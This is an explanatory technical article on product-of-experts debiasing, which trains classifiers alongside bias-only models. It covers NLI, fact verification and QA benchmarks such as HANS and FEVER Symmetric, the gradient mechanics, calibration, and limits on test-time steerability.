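# Product-of-experts debiasing with a bias-only model, and why it offers little steerability at test time

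## Dataset bias and the idea of training alongside a biased model

Product-of-experts debiasing trains a classifier on data that contain a known misleading pattern. Developers pair the classifier with a second model that sees only the misleading pattern, and during training they multiply the two models' predictions together. They then discard the second model, in the hope that the classifier has learned whatever the pattern could not explain. They therefore choose at training time which pattern the finished model should disregard, and the procedure does not provide a way for users to reverse that choice later with an instruction.

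### "Not" and contradiction

The usual example comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and labels a hypothesis as entailment (the premise makes it true), contradiction (the premise makes it false) or neutral (the premise leaves it open). Most of the work uses two large datasets: SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers more genres. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

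The quickest way to write a contradiction is to negate something. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one SNLI worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Habits like this create statistical patterns in the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, which should have left it no better than guessing. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%, and about 53% of MNLI, against a baseline of 35%. They also found that purpose clauses are associated with the neutral label, and generic words such as "animal" with entailment, though no single word is very frequent. Here, "not" stands for all of these patterns.

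A model that relies on dataset bias starts to make errors when someone other than a crowd worker writes the sentences. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) gives the pair "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats". A model that relies on negation labels this pair a contradiction, but the correct label is neutral because many people love dogs and not cats.

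In this example, "not" is a bias feature (many papers say "spurious feature"), meaning a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The core feature is the property that determines the correct label in every setting considered, which here is the relation between the two sentences' meanings. The dogs-and-cats pair is a bias-conflicting example, meaning its correct label differs from the one the bias feature predicts.

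Deleting the word "not" from the data would be a poor remedy, because negation changes a sentence's meaning and the core feature depends on it. According to He and colleagues, the bias lies in the relation between the feature and the label, not in the feature itself. In their formal version, the probability of each label given the bias feature changes between training and test data, while the relation between the label and the rest of the input stays the same. The remedy therefore has to keep the word in the input and change what the model learns from it.

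### Why training picks up the cue

An NLI classifier ends in three raw scores, one per label, which the field calls logits. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Training then adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions and the rest are split evenly between the other two labels. A model that gives each label a probability of one third has a loss of about 1.10 on every such example. A model that has learned only this pattern can predict 80/10/10, which lowers the average loss to about 0.64. That is a large reduction for detecting one token, and the loss formula has no term for whether the reduction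 came from a good reason.

Understanding the sentences would reduce the loss further, but most of the remaining loss comes from the bias-conflicting examples, and there are few of them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that where a shortcut is usually right, the loss "provides little incentive" to learn anything harder. They examined another NLI shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set that support it and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could fit those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

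Negation is also unevenly distributed across labels. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses an MNLI training split of 206,175 examples in which only 1,521, under 1%, pair an entailment label with a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation rather than on this smallest group, so rarity does not fully explain the errors.

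After training on MNLI, BERT scored 0% on pairs that merely swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT, the strongest model they tested, does well on other tasks that require telling the two apart, so limited capacity doesn't fully explain the failure. They attribute it in large part to the training data, which did too little to make BERT use what it could already represent.

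### Test sets that break the shortcut

Ordinary evaluation misses this because researchers normally test on a random held-out slice of the data. The test examples come from the same crowd workers with the same habits, so "not" predicts the label as well there as it did in training. Accuracy on such a slice is called in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data where the bias is absent or reversed, which researchers have to construct deliberately.

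The easiest way to build a harder test set is to filter an existing one. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MNLI test sets by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly, and called the examples it got wrong the hard set. The best of the three NLI models they retrained scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI it scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard part. A hard set still has artifacts, though. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in examples with the other two labels, so a model that had learned to treat "no" as evidence against contradiction would get some examples right for the wrong reason.

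McCoy and colleagues instead used templates to build HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that targets the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, which includes pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". All four models they trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on the first half. On the second half, most scores fell below 10%, where random guessing would get 50%.

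FEVER Symmetric comes from fact verification, where a model reads a claim and a passage of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. In the original FEVER training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labeled "refutes". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) wrote a second pair for each of 239 claim–evidence pairs, with the same label but stating the opposite fact. Matching both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs in which each claim appears once with each label, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than random guessing. A leading FEVER system scored 81.8% on the original data but 58.7% on these 956 pairs.

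The same problem arises in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. To create VQA-CP, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, reshuffled two existing datasets so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For "What sport…?", the most frequent answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test data. On the second version of the dataset, the accuracy of a model that never sees the picture drops from 43% to 16% on the new split. The strongest model they tried, which does see the picture, drops from 60% to 36%, so it was using the image somewhat but still relying heavily on guesses from the question.

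### Two meanings of "bias"

In everyday use, "bias" also means prejudice against a group of people, which the fifth test set, BBQ, measures. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote 325 question templates about documented stereotypes along nine social dimensions, including age, religion and disability, and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. Without more context, the right answer is some version of "unknown". A longer version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old. The stereotype label, meaning the answer the stereotype suggests, is the 78-year-old in both versions. When the context did determine the answer, the models they tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the right answer matched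 the stereotype.

The two senses coincide when a model uses a stereotype as a shortcut, predicting the answer from a person's group although the group doesn't determine it. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) treats BBQ this way. The social group mentioned in the question is the bias feature, which predicts the stereotype label, and the question's context is the core feature. A language model can learn such an association from its earlier training text, so the stereotype need not be specific to the dataset at hand. SNLI has some bias in both senses. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found gender, racial and religious stereotypes in the hypotheses its crowd workers wrote.

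Dataset bias can still need a different remedy from the biases studied in fairness research. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) contrast their problem with much fairness research, which tries to remove a feature such as gender from a model's internal representations. The features behind their dataset biases are essential to the task, so a model can't simply ignore them. From here on, "bias" alone means dataset bias.

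### Multiplying two models and keeping one

The tool that the debiasing work borrowed is older than any of these datasets. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several simple probability models, which he called experts, by multiplying the probabilities they give to each outcome and then rescaling so that the results sum to one. For an outcome d and experts f₁ to fₙ, with c running over all possible outcomes:

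P(d) = f₁(d) · … · fₙ(d) / Σ_c f₁(c) · … · fₙ(c)

A product of experts can be sharper than any of its members, because each expert can make a label unlikely by giving it a low probability. A mixture, the more familiar way to combine models, averages them and so can't be sharper than its sharpest member. Suppose one expert has evidence only against contradiction and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, while another has evidence only against neutral and gives 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Their average leaves entailment at 0.45, while their product, after rescaling, raises it to 0.69. Hinton gives the example of a model of sentences in which one expert checks that tenses agree and another checks that subject and verb agree in number. Each expert captures little about sentences, but together they exclude a lot.

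Hinton wanted to model whole images, so the sum in the denominator ran over every possible image, and most of his paper is about how to avoid computing it. For a classifier with three labels, the sum has only three terms and is easy to compute. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, so the product of two classifiers is softmax(log p + log b), which is the same as adding their logits and applying softmax once.

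For debiasing, one expert is a bias-only model, trained to predict the label from the bias features alone, with output distribution b. The other is the main model, which sees the whole input and has output distribution p. Training computes the loss on the product of p and b but uses that loss to update the main model. On a typical contradiction containing "not", b already favours the right label, so the product is nearly right even if p gives all three labels equal probability, and learning the cue would barely reduce the loss. On "I don't love cats", b is wrong, and the main model has to correct the product using something other than the cue. Hinton's method keeps every expert after training, but here the developer discards the bias-only model and uses p alone.

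Three groups developed this approach in 2019 and describe one another's work as concurrent. Clark et al. train the bias-only model before the main model and test the method on language and vision tasks. He et al. also work in two steps, but describe the second as fitting a residual, the part of the answer that the biased model leaves unexplained. With the usual loss, this gives the same product. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at once and stop the bias-only model's own loss from changing any parts the two share.

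### Robust or steerable

All three papers aimed for robustness, measured by accuracy on out-of-distribution test sets like the ones above. Test-time steerability is a different property, the ability to make a trained model answer the same input differently, without retraining, by specifying which feature it should use. Lamb and colleagues do this in the prompt with a focus instruction, a sentence that names a feature to use or ignore, and they define a separate target answer for each kind of instruction. In the running example, the target for the dogs-and-cats pair would be "neutral" if the instruction is to ignore negation words and "contradiction" if it is to go by them.

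A perfectly robust model predicts "neutral" both times, while a steerable one changes its prediction. Neither property implies the other. For example, a model could follow every focus instruction and still rely on the word "not" whenever the prompt contains no instruction.

Lamb and colleagues suggest one practical reason to want a model that will use a bias on request: comparing its answers with a feature in use and with it ignored can reveal how much the feature matters to its decisions. Another reason to test such requests is that a model that always ignores the bias feature will satisfy every instruction to ignore it, even when the instruction has no effect.

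They measure focus accuracy, the share of answers that match what the prompt asks for, which needs careful interpretation for the same reason. If a perfectly robust model is told to use the bias feature, its focus accuracy will equal the share of test examples on which the bias happens to point to the correct label. When that share is one in three, the model scores 33% and the lack of control is obvious, but when it is nine in ten, the model scores 90% without having responded to the instruction.

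## Building the bias-only model

The bias-only model is an ordinary classifier with an incomplete input. The developer extracts the bias features from each training example, for instance the hypothesis without its premise, and trains the model to predict the correct label from them. Its output b gives a probability for each label the main model could choose.

The bias-only model learns from correct labels, so its training doesn't push it towards wrong answers. It gives contradiction a high probability for "I don't love cats" because that is the best guess without the premise. The product uses the model's whole distribution, so its confidence matters as well as its first choice. In a later variant for language models, Lamb and colleagues train the bias-only model on stereotype labels instead.

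### Choosing the input

The simplest design gives the bias-only model only part of the input. For NLI it gets the hypothesis, and for FEVER it gets the claim. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attach a small network with three hidden layers to the main model, while He and colleagues fine-tune a separate BERT on the hypotheses. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues drop the image and most of the question. Their model gets only one of 65 question types, which correspond to opening words such as "What color is". It can still learn, for example, that "2" is a common answer to "How many…" questions.

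Dropping a sentence doesn't work for word overlap, because the cue lies in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. For HANS, developers use hand-designed features instead. Clark and colleagues use five: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, the percentage that do, and two measures of the distance between the two sentences' word vectors. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a similar list, but add whether the hypothesis forms a subtree of the premise's parse tree. Their classifier has just two hidden layers of six units each.

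Overlap helps separate entailment from neutral and contradiction, but it does little to distinguish those two from each other. Clark and colleagues therefore force the bias-only model to give neutral and contradiction equal probability. They also reweight the data so that entailment and non-entailment count equally, which stops the model from learning how common each label is.

Question answering needs a different kind of restriction. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a passage, and the adversarial version adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The shortcut is to look for the sentence with the most question words. Clark and colleagues capture it with TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the bias-only model can favour a sentence but can't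 pick out the answer within it.

A second, filtered version of this model ignores pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never share those with the question. On one adversarial set, the main model's F1 score (the word overlap between its answer and the correct one) was 42.5 without debiasing, 44.4 with the plain TF-IDF model and 47.2 with the filtered one. Clark and colleagues expected this, since the filtered model more closely matches how the test set was built. A developer who doesn't know how future inputs will differ from the training data can't tailor the bias-only model to them.

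They also built a test called TriviaQA-CP by removing all questions about people, or all questions about locations, from the training data and then testing on them. A model trained without location questions can learn that place names are never the answer. To capture this bias, the bias-only model gets the output of a named-entity tagger, a program that marks names of people, places and so on in the passage. Words without a tag get the average score of the tagged words, so that the model doesn't favor names in general.

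### Training it first or alongside

The two-step versions from Clark and colleagues and from He and colleagues freeze the bias-only model before training the main model, so a developer can compute b once for each example and store it. Both models train on the same examples, which is a risk because a bias-only model that memorises some of them will be confident on them for reasons unrelated to the bias. Clark and colleagues advise developers to minimise this overfitting, though they think most bias-only models are too simple for it to be a problem.

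Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues avoid the separate training run by making the bias-only model a branch on top of the main model. The two may share an encoder, the part of the network that turns sentences into vectors. The bias-only loss falls when negation in the hypothesis becomes easier to detect and to link with contradiction, so if that loss could update the encoder, training would build the shortcut into the network that the developer wants to keep. To prevent this, they let the loss update only the branch's own layers.

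The bias-only model's predictions, b, also change during joint training. At the start the branch has learned nothing, so its predictions are close to uniform and the main model trains almost as it would without debiasing. In principle, the main model could pick up some of the shortcut then. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report results on HANS similar to those of Clark and colleagues, which suggests that the effect is small, but the two groups used different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training schedule.

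### Several biases at once

MNLI has both the negation shortcut and the overlap shortcut, and a model debiased against one can still use the other. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues handle this by training a separate bias-only model for each bias and multiplying all of them with the main model. With K biases, the combined prediction is:

softmax(log p + log b₁ + … + log b_K)

They chose not to put all the bias features into one classifier, "to avoid learning relations between biased features". The negation pattern that McCoy and colleagues found among MNLI's exceptions to the overlap shortcut suggests why such relations matter. A classifier with both overlap and negation features could learn that high overlap means entailment unless the premise contains a negation the hypothesis lacks. That rule is closer to real inference than either shortcut, and it would correctly classify some of the bias-conflicting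 examples that the main model is supposed to learn from.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues didn't test the single classifier, but He and colleagues use something like it. One of their bias-only models combines word overlap, negation and the difference in sentence length, and they judge it the best of their three designs on HANS. So combining features can work, at least when the test targets one of them.

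A weakness of using separate models is that multiplying their predictions counts overlapping evidence twice. Suppose two bias-only models both respond to the word "not", and each gives contradiction 0.8 and each of the other two labels 0.1. Their rescaled product gives contradiction 0.97, even though the second model adds no new evidence. The main model then gets too little training on those examples. In the experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the joint product still improved accuracy on the tests for both biases.

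### Too weak, too strong, or the wrong bias

A bias-only model that fails to capture the bias gives every label about the same probability. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by these changes almost nothing, so the main model learns the shortcut as usual. If the bias-only model captures only part of the shortcut, training still rewards the main model for learning the rest.

The opposite failure is a bias-only model that is good at the real task. He et al. tried one that adds up the word vectors in each sentence, which discards word order but keeps a lot of information about meaning. It labeled 81.2% of SNLI correctly, against 61.8% for the hypothesis-only model. When they trained several main models against it, one that also ignored word order fell from 85.3% to 62.6% on the ordinary SNLI test set, because almost everything it could learn was already in the bias-only model. BERT,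 which can learn much more than a bag of words, fell from 90.8% to 84.7%.

Hypothesis-only models have a milder form of the same problem. He et al. showed this by adding a label word to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, which was correct at a chosen rate in training and random at test time. Debiasing with a hypothesis-only model made accuracy much less sensitive to the added word, but accuracy was still lower than when they removed the training examples where the word matched the label and trained on the rest. They attributed the gap to legitimate features of the hypothesis that the bias-only model had learned along with the planted one.

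*Guide the Learner* (2023) makes the related objection that a correct prediction from the bias-only model doesn't prove that the example is biased. Given the pair "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open", the bias-only model gets the label right because of "not", so the product gives the main model little to learn from the pair, even though the pair shows what negation means.

A bias-only model can also capture a real bias that has little to do with the errors the developer cares about. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. debiased BERT with a hypothesis-only model, its HANS accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%, whereas using the overlap features raised it to 66.3%. In He et al.'s experiments, however, a hypothesis-only model substantially improved BERT on the non-entailment half of HANS, although it has no access to word overlap. HANS scores vary widely between training runs of the same model,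 which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a developer can't count on a bias-only model built for one bias to remove another.

### Matching capacity to the bias

Most of this work assumed that a small classifier is the right choice because shortcuts are easy to learn. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption by varying the size of the bias-only model while keeping BERT-base as the main model. The bias-only models were a simple classifier (logistic regression for MNLI, a small neural network for FEVER) and five sizes of BERT, from BERT-tiny (about 4 million parameters) to BERT-base (110 million).

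They studied five biases separately. For each one, they trained the bias-only model on a subset of examples that have the bias, so that other biases would interfere less. They then measured the main model on a challenge set of held-out examples where following the bias gives the wrong label. For MNLI, they could find these by rule, for instance by taking examples whose hypothesis contains a negation but whose label isn't contradiction. For FEVER, where no rule identifies the bias, they used a BERT-base model trained on the full input. They counted the examples it could label from one sentence alone as biased and used the ones it got wrong as the challenge set.

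The table shows the main model's accuracy (%) on each challenge set, averaged over three runs. It omits BERT-small and BERT-medium because neither was best for any of the biases.

| Bias | No bias-only model | Simple classifier | BERT-tiny | BERT-mini | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (FEVER) | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Evidence only (FEVER) | 88.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
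| All hypothesis words in premise (MNLI) | 28.6 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 37.8 |
| Hypothesis a subsequence of premise (MNLI) | 14.4 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 29.9 |
| Negation in hypothesis (MNLI) | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 60.8 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single size works best for every bias. The exact ranking is uncertain, because many of the gaps between neighbouring sizes are within the variation across runs. The FEVER result for claims may also be circular, since BERT-base both defined the challenge set and was the best bias-only model for it. The clearest result is in the last row, for negation, which is a simple cue. No bias-only model improved much on ordinary training, and BERT-base lowered the main model's score by 16 points. A model of that size can learn a lot about inference from the examples with negation, and the product then makes the main model less likely to learn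 the same things.

Combining the best bias-only model for each bias raised accuracy on FEVER Symmetric from 58.3% to 69.1%, compared with 59.9% for the usual small network. Accuracy also rose on the ordinary FEVER development set, from 86.1% to 93.3%. Debiasing usually lowers in-distribution accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain the increase, so the FEVER numbers deserve some caution. On HANS, the combination reached 70.6%, compared with 67.1% with logistic regression.

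Zhao and colleagues also found a case where debiasing targeted the wrong bias. HANS contains no examples with negation in the hypothesis, and debiasing against negation with BERT-tiny lowered accuracy on HANS from 63.1% to 59.9%. To choose the right model size and target bias by their method, a developer needs a challenge set for each bias, and so must know what the biases are.

### Leaving the bias unnamed

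The most common objection to this approach is that a developer can only build a bias-only model for a shortcut that someone has already noticed. Finding a dataset's biases takes time and may require details of how the annotators worked. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody has to identify the bias beforehand. They replaced the bias-only model with a weak learner, a small model that gets the whole input and the ordinary training data. They hypothesized that a model with so little capacity would learn mostly shortcuts.

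Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters, as their weak learner. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, where it reached 67% against BERT-base's 84%, then froze it and trained BERT-base in a product with it. To find out what it had learned, they sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 46% it had predicted contradiction, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. In 51% it had predicted entailment, and most of those pairs had at least five words in common. So the weak learner had learned both known shortcuts on its own. They also noticed that words like "dull" and "boring" often led it to predict contradiction, but they looked mainly for biases that earlier papers had reported, so it may have learned others.

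On HANS, the weak learner relied almost entirely on the overlap shortcut, scoring 99.8% on the half where the shortcut works and 0.4% on the other half. Training against it raised BERT-base's score from 26.7% to 56.4% on the harder half and lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the easier one. The average of the two halves is about 69%, close to the 68% that Clark and colleagues got with overlap features designed for the purpose. Weakening a model by other means also seems to work. Sanh and colleagues cite concurrent work that got similar results with a full-size BERT fine-tuned on only 2,000 examples.

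A weak learner is less precise than a bias-only model built for a known bias. Debiasing with a weak learner gained about 5 points on FEVER Symmetric, compared with about 10 for the claim-only model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. On adversarial SQuAD, the plain product raised the score on one test set by a point and slightly lowered it on the other, while performance on ordinary SQuAD fell from 88.7 to 83.1 F1. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak learner had picked up useful information on SQuAD, and that it was a mistake to remove all of it. Adding back some of the ordinary loss recovered part of the drop and improved both adversarial scores.

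The method also depends heavily on the weak learner staying weak. When Sanh and colleagues used a 41-million-parameter BERT as the weak learner, the main model answered "not entailment" to nearly everything, so it scored 97% on the harder half of HANS but only 3% on the easier half and 28% on MNLI. The larger learner got so many training examples right that the main model had little to learn from except the learner's mistakes.

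For image classification, *DeNetDM* (2024) builds a product from two networks of different depth and makes the deeper one the biased expert, so a biased model isn't always a small one. A developer who doesn't specify the bias still has to guess which kind of model will learn it.

The larger loss is control over what the main model learns to disregard. A developer who uses a hypothesis-only model or a list of overlap features has chosen the information to train against and can tell users what it was. With a weak learner, the main model is trained against whatever a small network happened to learn, which someone has to work out afterwards by reading that network's errors. This also matters for steerability, because a focus instruction has to name a feature.

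Automatic discovery could offer an alternative to naming every bias by hand or naming none. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text classifiers for shortcuts and writes each one as a true-or-false expression that people can read. Developers can then check whether the model should ignore a proposed shortcut before using its expression as an input for debiasing.

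## How multiplying the predictions changes what the main model learns

However the developer obtains the bias-only model, its predictions affect the main model in one place, the training loss. For each example, the combined prediction q is

q = softmax(log p + log b), which means qₖ = pₖbₖ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

and the loss is the cross-entropy −log q_y, where y is the correct label. Ordinary training would use −log p_y.

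### The push on each label

Training updates the main model's parameters through its logits, z. Since p = softmax(z), log p equals z minus a constant that is the same for every label, and the outer softmax cancels that constant. So q = softmax(z + log b), and the loss is

−log q_y = −z_y − log b_y + log Σⱼ bⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zₖ is qₖ. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct label and nothing otherwise, and log b_y doesn't depend on the main model. The gradient on the logit for label k is therefore

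qₖ − 1 if k is the correct label, and qₖ if it isn't

Ordinary training gives the same expression with p in place of q. Each update moves the logits against the gradient, so it pushes the correct label's logit up in proportion to 1 − q_y and every other label's logit down in proportion to qₖ.

For a hypothesis containing "not", the bias-only model might predict b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for entailment, neutral and contradiction. An untrained main model gives each label one third, so the combined prediction q equals b. In ordinary training, the push on the correct label's logit would be 0.667. Here it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the correct label is contradiction and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it is entailment. The main model therefore learns much less from an example that follows the shortcut and more from an exception to it.

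The push also lasts longer on exceptions. Suppose the main model has learned to predict p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the entailment example. Multiplying by b gives 0.07, 0.02 and 0.08, which rescale to about (0.41, 0.12, 0.47). The main model is already right, but the product still favours contradiction, so the push on entailment is 0.59 instead of the ordinary 0.3. Because b favours contradiction over entailment by eight to one, the main model has to favour entailment over contradiction by more than eight to one before the product favours entailment. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a similar term to the logits and describes its effect as a margin, a lead that the correct label must have over its rivals. Here the margin is log 8, or about 2.1 logits.

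Sanh and colleagues found the same pattern in the two-label case. When the biased model is confidently wrong, the main model keeps receiving updates even at a logit of 5, where it already gives the correct label a probability above 99%. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the example doesn't change the main model. If the biased model's prediction is uniform, the update is the same as in ordinary training.

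He and colleagues rewrite the loss in a way that separates its two effects. Up to a constant, it equals

−log p_y + log Σₖ bₖpₖ

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is large when the two models put their probability on the same labels, and it doesn't depend on the correct label. By itself, it would push the main model away from the bias-only model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The ordinary loss counteracts this push when the shortcut works and reinforces it when the shortcut fails.

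### Why the pushes cancel

The main model doesn't learn the shortcut, even slowly. Most hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, and each of these still gives the model a small push towards contradiction, but the exceptions give larger pushes in the other direction that exactly offset the small ones.

Suppose a set of 100 hypotheses with "not" contains 80 contradictions, 10 entailments and 10 neutral examples. With an untrained main model, each contradiction pushes the contradiction logit up by 0.2 and each of the other 20 examples pushes it down by 0.8, so the two totals of 16 cancel. The entailment logit gets 10 upward pushes of 0.9 and 90 downward pushes of 0.1, which also cancel. Under the ordinary loss, the contradiction logit would get a net upward push of about 47, and training would keep raising it until the model gave contradiction a probability of 80% for hypotheses with "not".

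In general, the average push on label k, over all examples with the same bias feature, is the share of those examples whose label is k minus the average of qₖ. If the main model gives every label the same probability, qₖ = bₖ. So if b also matches the true label frequencies given the bias feature, the average push is zero and training doesn't push the main model to learn the shortcut. If the main model has already learned the shortcut, so that p = b, training pushes it back. The product is then about (0.015, 0.015, 0.97), so the average push on contradiction is 0.8 − 0.97 = −0.17.

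The pushes cancel only for changes that affect all 100 examples in the same way. If some other property separates the 20 exceptions from the 80 contradictions, the pushes within each group point in the same direction, and the main model can lower the loss by learning that property. In "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", the property might be that the two sentences are about different animals.

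### When the bias-only model's confidence is wrong

The argument requires b to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives contradiction a probability of 80%, the example is a contradiction about 80% of the time. If b is overconfident and predicts (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) for the same 100 hypotheses, the average push on contradiction becomes 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16. A main model that uses only the word "not" would then settle at about (0.46, 0.46, 0.08), so it would treat negation as evidence against contradiction. If b is underconfident and predicts (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the same main model would settle at about (0.21, 0.21, 0.57) and keep part of the shortcut. The bias-only model can have the same accuracy in all three cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it is calibrated.

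Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in theory and experiments in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. For a task with two equally common labels, they proved that once the calibration error passes a threshold, any further error makes the debiased model agree less often with the label that the core features imply. The threshold tends to be lower when the core features leave the label uncertain, as they do in NLI, where people often disagree about the answer. They also proved that the debiased model departs from the best in-distribution prediction exactly when b gives that prediction a higher probability than the full input justifies, so overconfidence can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

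They then found that the usual bias-only models were poorly calibrated, so they added a calibration step between training the bias-only model and the main model, and tried two methods. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's logits by a single number, which changes its confidence but never which label it ranks highest. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to its log-probabilities, so it can correct each label differently. For the claim-only model on FEVER, Dirichlet calibration reduced the calibration error from 7.1 to 1.7, while temperature scaling reduced it to 6.2. For the model using overlap features on MNLI, the error fell from 9.8 to 4.5 with Dirichlet calibration and to 7.7 with temperature scaling.

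The table shows the main model's accuracy (%), averaged over five runs, after Xiong and colleagues trained it in a product with each version of the bias-only model.

| Bias-only model | Test data | No debiasing | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | FEVER Symmetric | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Claim only | FEVER development set | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
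| Overlap features | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Overlap features | MNLI development set | 84.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI hard set | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI development set | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

Calibration produced its clearest gain on FEVER Symmetric. On HANS, the gain was smaller than the uncalibrated product's standard deviation of 3.4 points, and on the hard set calibration made almost no difference. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate, so its results can't be attributed to better confidence alone. Temperature scaling isolates the effect of better confidence, and its gains on the two challenge sets were only about a point.

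The MNLI development results fit the second theorem well. The overlap model was overconfident, and calibrating it recovered most of the lost in-distribution accuracy. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so calibration made it more confident, and the main model's accuracy fell slightly. In image classification, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent improvement, possibly because people rarely disagree about what a picture shows.

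### What the main model represents at the optimum

The pushes explain how training treats the shortcut, but not what the main model's predictions mean at the end of it. Clark and colleagues answer that with a short derivation. Split the input x into the bias features, x_B, and everything else, x_R, and write P for true probabilities in the training data. Bayes' rule, applied while holding x_R fixed, gives

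P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_R) · P(x_B | y, x_R)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling over the labels". Now assume that x_B and x_R are conditionally independent given the label. In the running example, this means that if someone already knows that a pair is a contradiction, the rest of the pair tells them nothing more about whether the hypothesis contains "not". The second factor then simplifies to P(x_B | y). Applying Bayes' rule again turns P(x_B | y) into P(y | x_B) · P(x_B) / P(y), and P(x_B) drops out because it is the same for every label. The result is

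P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x_R) · P(y | x_B) / P(y)

Dividing by P(y), the class prior, avoids counting each label's frequency twice, because both of the other factors already reflect it. Suppose that 60% of examples are entailments and 20% have each of the other labels, and that neither part of an input is informative about its label. Both factors are then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and multiplying them without the division would give entailment a probability of 82% instead of 60%.

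Clark and colleagues leave the class prior out in practice. The three labels in MNLI are about equally common, so dividing by the prior changes almost nothing. Their bias-only models for question answering select a position in a passage and can't easily learn a prior. On VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues want to remove the prior anyway. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) presents a later method that keeps the prior as a separate factor in the product, so that neither model has to learn it.

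Cross-entropy is lowest when the combined prediction equals the true distribution, q = P(y | x). Since q is proportional to p · b, the best possible main model satisfies

p ∝ P(y | x) / b

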